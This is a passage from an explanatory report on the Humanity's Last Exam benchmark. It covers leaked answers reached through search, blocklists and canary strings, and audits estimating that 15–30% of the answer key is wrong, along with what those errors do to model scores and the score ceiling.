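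That is small beside the gains from tools, but the method could find only one kind of leak and would miss a copy on another website or a paper that quotes a question with its answer. Han and colleagues looked for these by limiting the search to pages from before HLE's release. Accuracy stayed well above the level without search, which means much of the benefit came from older pages that could not have contained the exam. But it was lower than with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, so newer pages also helped, through leaked answers, new research or both. Perplexity's date filter is imperfect, so this test cannot measure the leaks exactly.

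The 3.4% figure may not apply to other developers' systems. Han and colleagues also tested Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models with their own search tools, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. The researchers suspect the tools could not read the site's dataset previews, but later systems may be able to.

Many developers now block websites likely to contain the answers. A copy of OpenAI's chart in Stark Insider (2025) labels GPT-5 Pro's 42.0% "Python + search with blocklist". In July 2026, Zoom found some mention of filtering for 29 of the 39 systems on its full-set leaderboard, including the top eight. It found none for OpenAI's original deep research, whose launch page describes blocking websites with leaked answers only for GAIA.

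A blocklist works only for websites the developer knows about, and Zoom warns that blocking Hugging Face alone is not enough. Han and colleagues recommend also checking the retrieved text for the exam questions. Another safeguard is a canary string, a unique piece of text in a dataset that lets developers find the dataset and remove it from training data. Some people who copied HLE deleted its canary string.

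### The private questions

Blocklists cannot help if a model learned the answers in training, as any model released after January 2025 could have. Learning them would raise its no-tools score too. The organisers' private questions could test for this, but only a fairly large gap between public and private scores would be convincing. With 500 private questions, a model that scored 50% on the public set would need to score about 45% or lower on the private set.

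The private questions could also help show whether systems use search to work out answers or to find leaked ones. If nobody has posted the private questions online, a system whose score rises as much with tools on those questions as on the public ones is probably not relying on leaks.

Phan and colleagues kept a second private set, drawn from questions that arrived after the launch. Neither the leaderboard as it stood in August 2025 nor the *Nature* paper of January 2026 reports scores on private questions.

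## How many answers in the key are wrong, and what does that do to the scores?

Reviewers have found wrong or disputed answers in roughly 15% to 30% of the questions they checked, depending on the subject and on what they counted as an error. If 15% to 25% of the whole key is wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 75% to 85%. The best score so far is 65%. These errors therefore make models look weaker than they are, and they cannot explain why scores rose.

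### How errors got into the key

Reviewers were free to stop checking an answer after five minutes, and few people can check a research-level derivation in that time. Much of the answer key therefore depends on trusting whoever wrote the question.

The difficulty filter raised the share of wrong answers, because it kept questions that models failed, and a model also "failed" when the contributor's own answer was wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 logged attempts came with a wrong answer, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass, because a model seldom makes the same mistake as the contributor. About 13,000 questions passed in total, so about 27% of them would have a wrong answer.

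### FutureHouse's audit of biology and chemistry

FutureHouse builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. When it tried them on HLE's biology and chemistry questions, it found some of the questions puzzling. It then had experts compare the benchmark's answers and written solutions with published research. In July 2025 it reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature.

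That margin may be too narrow. By the usual formula, a 95% margin of 3.7 points requires a sample of about 580 questions, but HLE has only about 450 in biology and chemistry, including those with images. FutureHouse may have reduced the margin to account for checking a large share of a small set. But 3.7 points is also the standard error for a sample of 150, and if FutureHouse calculated that instead, the 95% range is about 22% to 36%.

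One of its examples is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element, and laboratories have made only five atoms of it. Oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon, but chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some argue that it is too reactive to be noble. Papers that list the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, do not count it as terrestrial matter. A chemist who followed those papers would probably answer radon, and the judge would mark that wrong.

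Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule can be used after being opened in a sterile environment. The key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. FutureHouse also found a misleading presentation slide that leads AI research tools to answer "one hour", and suspected that the question's author had made the same mistake.

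The evidence is weaker in other cases. For example, the key says that adult snakeflies feed on nectar. FutureHouse could find no good source for this, but that doesn't prove it false. The 29% therefore includes doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones.

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the pressure to write questions that AI models couldn't answer. It argued that this encouraged trick questions that confused even the people who wrote and reviewed them. It published a subset, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, that its experts and its own research tools had validated. Because the tools helped choose the questions, the subset may favour the kinds of systems FutureHouse sells or studies.

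### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues reported lower rates. They recruited students from leading US universities to fully solve samples of questions. When a student disputed an answer, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The organisers ran two of these audits, each on 200 questions. They used the first to identify faulty types of question, then fixed or removed similar ones. In the second, the expert disagreement rate was 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points for a sample of 200.

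In response to FutureHouse, the exam's creators also reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one expert objected. They said this stricter rule was close to FutureHouse's method. The 25% figure is within the wider range for FutureHouse's result.

The share of questions flagged as wrong depends on how many reviewers must object, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and two reviewers check each question independently. Each reviewer spots 80% of the wrong answers but also objects to 5% of the right ones. If one objection is enough, they flag 27% of the questions, including many whose answers are right. If both must object, they flag only 13% and miss many of the wrong answers.

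The organisers also argued that such disagreement is normal in expert-level benchmarks, since physicians, for example, often differ on complex health topics. That defence is reasonable for a disputed medical question, but less so for a physics problem with one numerical answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 exact-match physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The key's answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The key's answer was based on ten million, but one million is equally standard.

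The organisers' paid search for errors ended in March 2025, so the errors FutureHouse found in July probably remained after it. Phan and colleagues then announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version they would keep correcting. They report on the leaderboard page that the Center for AI Safety released an updated version on 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. They intend researchers to switch to it once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original set.

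HLE-Rolling scores will not isolate the effect of the corrections, because the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Corrections should raise scores, while harder questions should lower them. The swap also uses up private questions that could have helped test for contamination.

### Alibaba's revision of the whole exam

The largest check came in February 2026 from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately. The researchers also had several AI models attempt each question eight times and compared the models' answers with the key. Alibaba's own experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged.

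In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and Alibaba's experts chose between the repairs or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because the experts could not settle the answer without specialist knowledge or an assumption the question didn't state. Alibaba attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so the revised group has no questions from engineering or the humanities.

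Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the rationale, which the judge never uses, and others fixed the wording or notation of a question whose answer was already right, so the total is not a count of wrong answers. The test results give a better idea of how many revisions affected scoring. Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times on the text-only questions and averaged the results. In the table below, "revised questions" means those whose question or answer changed, and the last column is an estimate from the other figures.

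| Model | All questions, before and after | Revised questions, before and after | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% | 35% |
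| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 (fast reasoning) | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% | 24% |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the revised questions. Only the revised questions can have caused the overall gain, so

share revised = gain on all questions / gain on revised questions

For Gemini 3 Pro this is 7.78 / 29.94, or 26%. The figure also rounds to 26% for four other models, and is 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions, or about 560, had a revision that could affect scoring. At least 240 of the 1,143 revisions must have changed only the rationale, even if all 342 image questions were among those revised.

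Not all of the 560 questions had a wrong answer in the key. The two strongest models in the table had already matched the original key on a fifth of them, which would be surprising if every answer had been wrong. But the 689 uncertain questions probably include more errors. Among questions that failed the first stage, the reviewers judged 37% of the answers invalid in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. If questions in these subjects failed that stage as often as in the exam as a whole, about 27% of all mathematics answers and 28% of all biology and medicine answers are wrong. The biology and medicine figure is close to FutureHouse's.

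After the corrections, every model scored at least slightly higher on the revised questions than on the others, as the last column of the table shows. Grok 4.1 scored 43% against 24%. The difficulty filter could explain this. A question with a correct key had to be hard to pass the filter, but an easy question could also pass if its key was wrong. Once the key is corrected, models can get credit for answering that easy question correctly.

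The review method could also explain it. The experts saw the models' answers, and if several models gave the same answer and it differed from the key, that may have swayed an expert who was unsure. One correction was to a question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft when the two models are identical. The key's answer was "less than always", because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences. Alibaba changed it to "always", which is right in theory, but the original answer describes what can happen on real hardware.

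Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, one of which appears in the table. The revision does not seem to have favoured that model, since four of the other six gained more. However, its scores before the revision are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which looks like a copying error, so its figures may be unreliable.

The corrections also made the models appear less overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56% to 49%, and GPT-5.2's from 45% to 36%. These falls are about as large as the gains in accuracy, so part of the apparent overconfidence had come from wrong answers in the key, and the models had not become better at judging their own answers.

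### The score ceiling

A simple model shows how wrong answers affect a score:

score = a × (1 − e) + m × e

Here e is the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m is the share of the wrong-key questions on which the model gives the key's wrong answer. A fully correct model has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e, which is the score ceiling. The ceiling is 85% if 15% of the key's answers are wrong, and 75% if 25% are.

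If m is zero, dividing a score by the ceiling gives the model's accuracy on the sound questions:

| Score | Conditions | Accuracy on sound questions if 15% of the key is wrong | If 25% is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1, 8.0% (January 2025) | No tools | 9% | 11% |
| Best on the organisers' leaderboard, 54.8% (November 2026) | No tools | 64% | 73% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 59.0% (June 2026) | No tools | 69% | 79% |
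| Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% (September 2026) | With tools | 76% | 87% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. Dividing Gemini 3 Pro's original score by 0.74 gives 55%, but the model scored 48% on Alibaba's corrected version. Some of the questions Alibaba revised already had a usable answer in the key, and some of the uncertain questions it left unchanged may still have a wrong one.

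Claude Fable 5.1 is 20 points below the higher ceiling and 10 below the lower one. If models never match a wrong answer in the key, its score of 65% also means that at most 35% of the key's answers are wrong. The ceiling alone would explain the very slow progress since April 2026 only if the true error rate were close to 35%.

A score above the ceiling would be suspicious. Suppose 25% of the key's answers, or 625, are wrong and a model scores 80%. Even if it correctly answered every question whose listed answer is right, it would also have to match the key's wrong answer on at least 125 others. On exact-match questions that would hardly ever happen by chance, so the model would most likely have seen the key. Other possible explanations are that it repeated a mistake from a public source, as research tools do with the ampule question, or that the estimated error rate is too high.

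Researchers could test whether a model has learned the key without waiting for such a score. They could take exact-match questions whose original answers are clearly wrong and count how often the model gives those answers. A model that had learned the key would give them far more often than one that worked the problems out.

The same wrong answers affect every model's score. If e is fixed and m is zero, the difference in score between two models is (1 − e) times the difference in their accuracy on the sound questions. The rise of 51 points from o1 to Claude Mythos 5 would then mean a rise of 60 points on the sound questions if the error rate is 15%, or 68 points if it is 25%. Errors could add to a rise only if models began to match more of the wrong answers, or if the organisers corrected the key between the two tests.

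Errors do make it harder to tell good models apart. With 25% of the key wrong, a gap of 10 points on the sound questions shrinks to 7.5 points on the exam. The seven models in Alibaba's tests kept the same ranking after the corrections, but their scores were much further apart than those of the leading models are now. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested 29 models on the text-only multiple-choice questions. Using item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, they concluded that these questions may separate the strongest models poorly. However, only a quarter of the exam is multiple-choice.

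### HLE-Diamond

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index of model performance with HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis calls the set "refined" but does not explain how the organisers chose the questions, and it gives no error rate for the new key. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer each question once, without tools, and a model judge marks the answers.

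Before Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%.

If a quarter of the answers to the reasoning questions were wrong, a score of 78% would be above the ceiling. The new key may therefore be more accurate than the old one, but with 500 questions the margin of error is almost four points either way. Contamination could also have raised the scores, since HLE-Diamond is not a private test.
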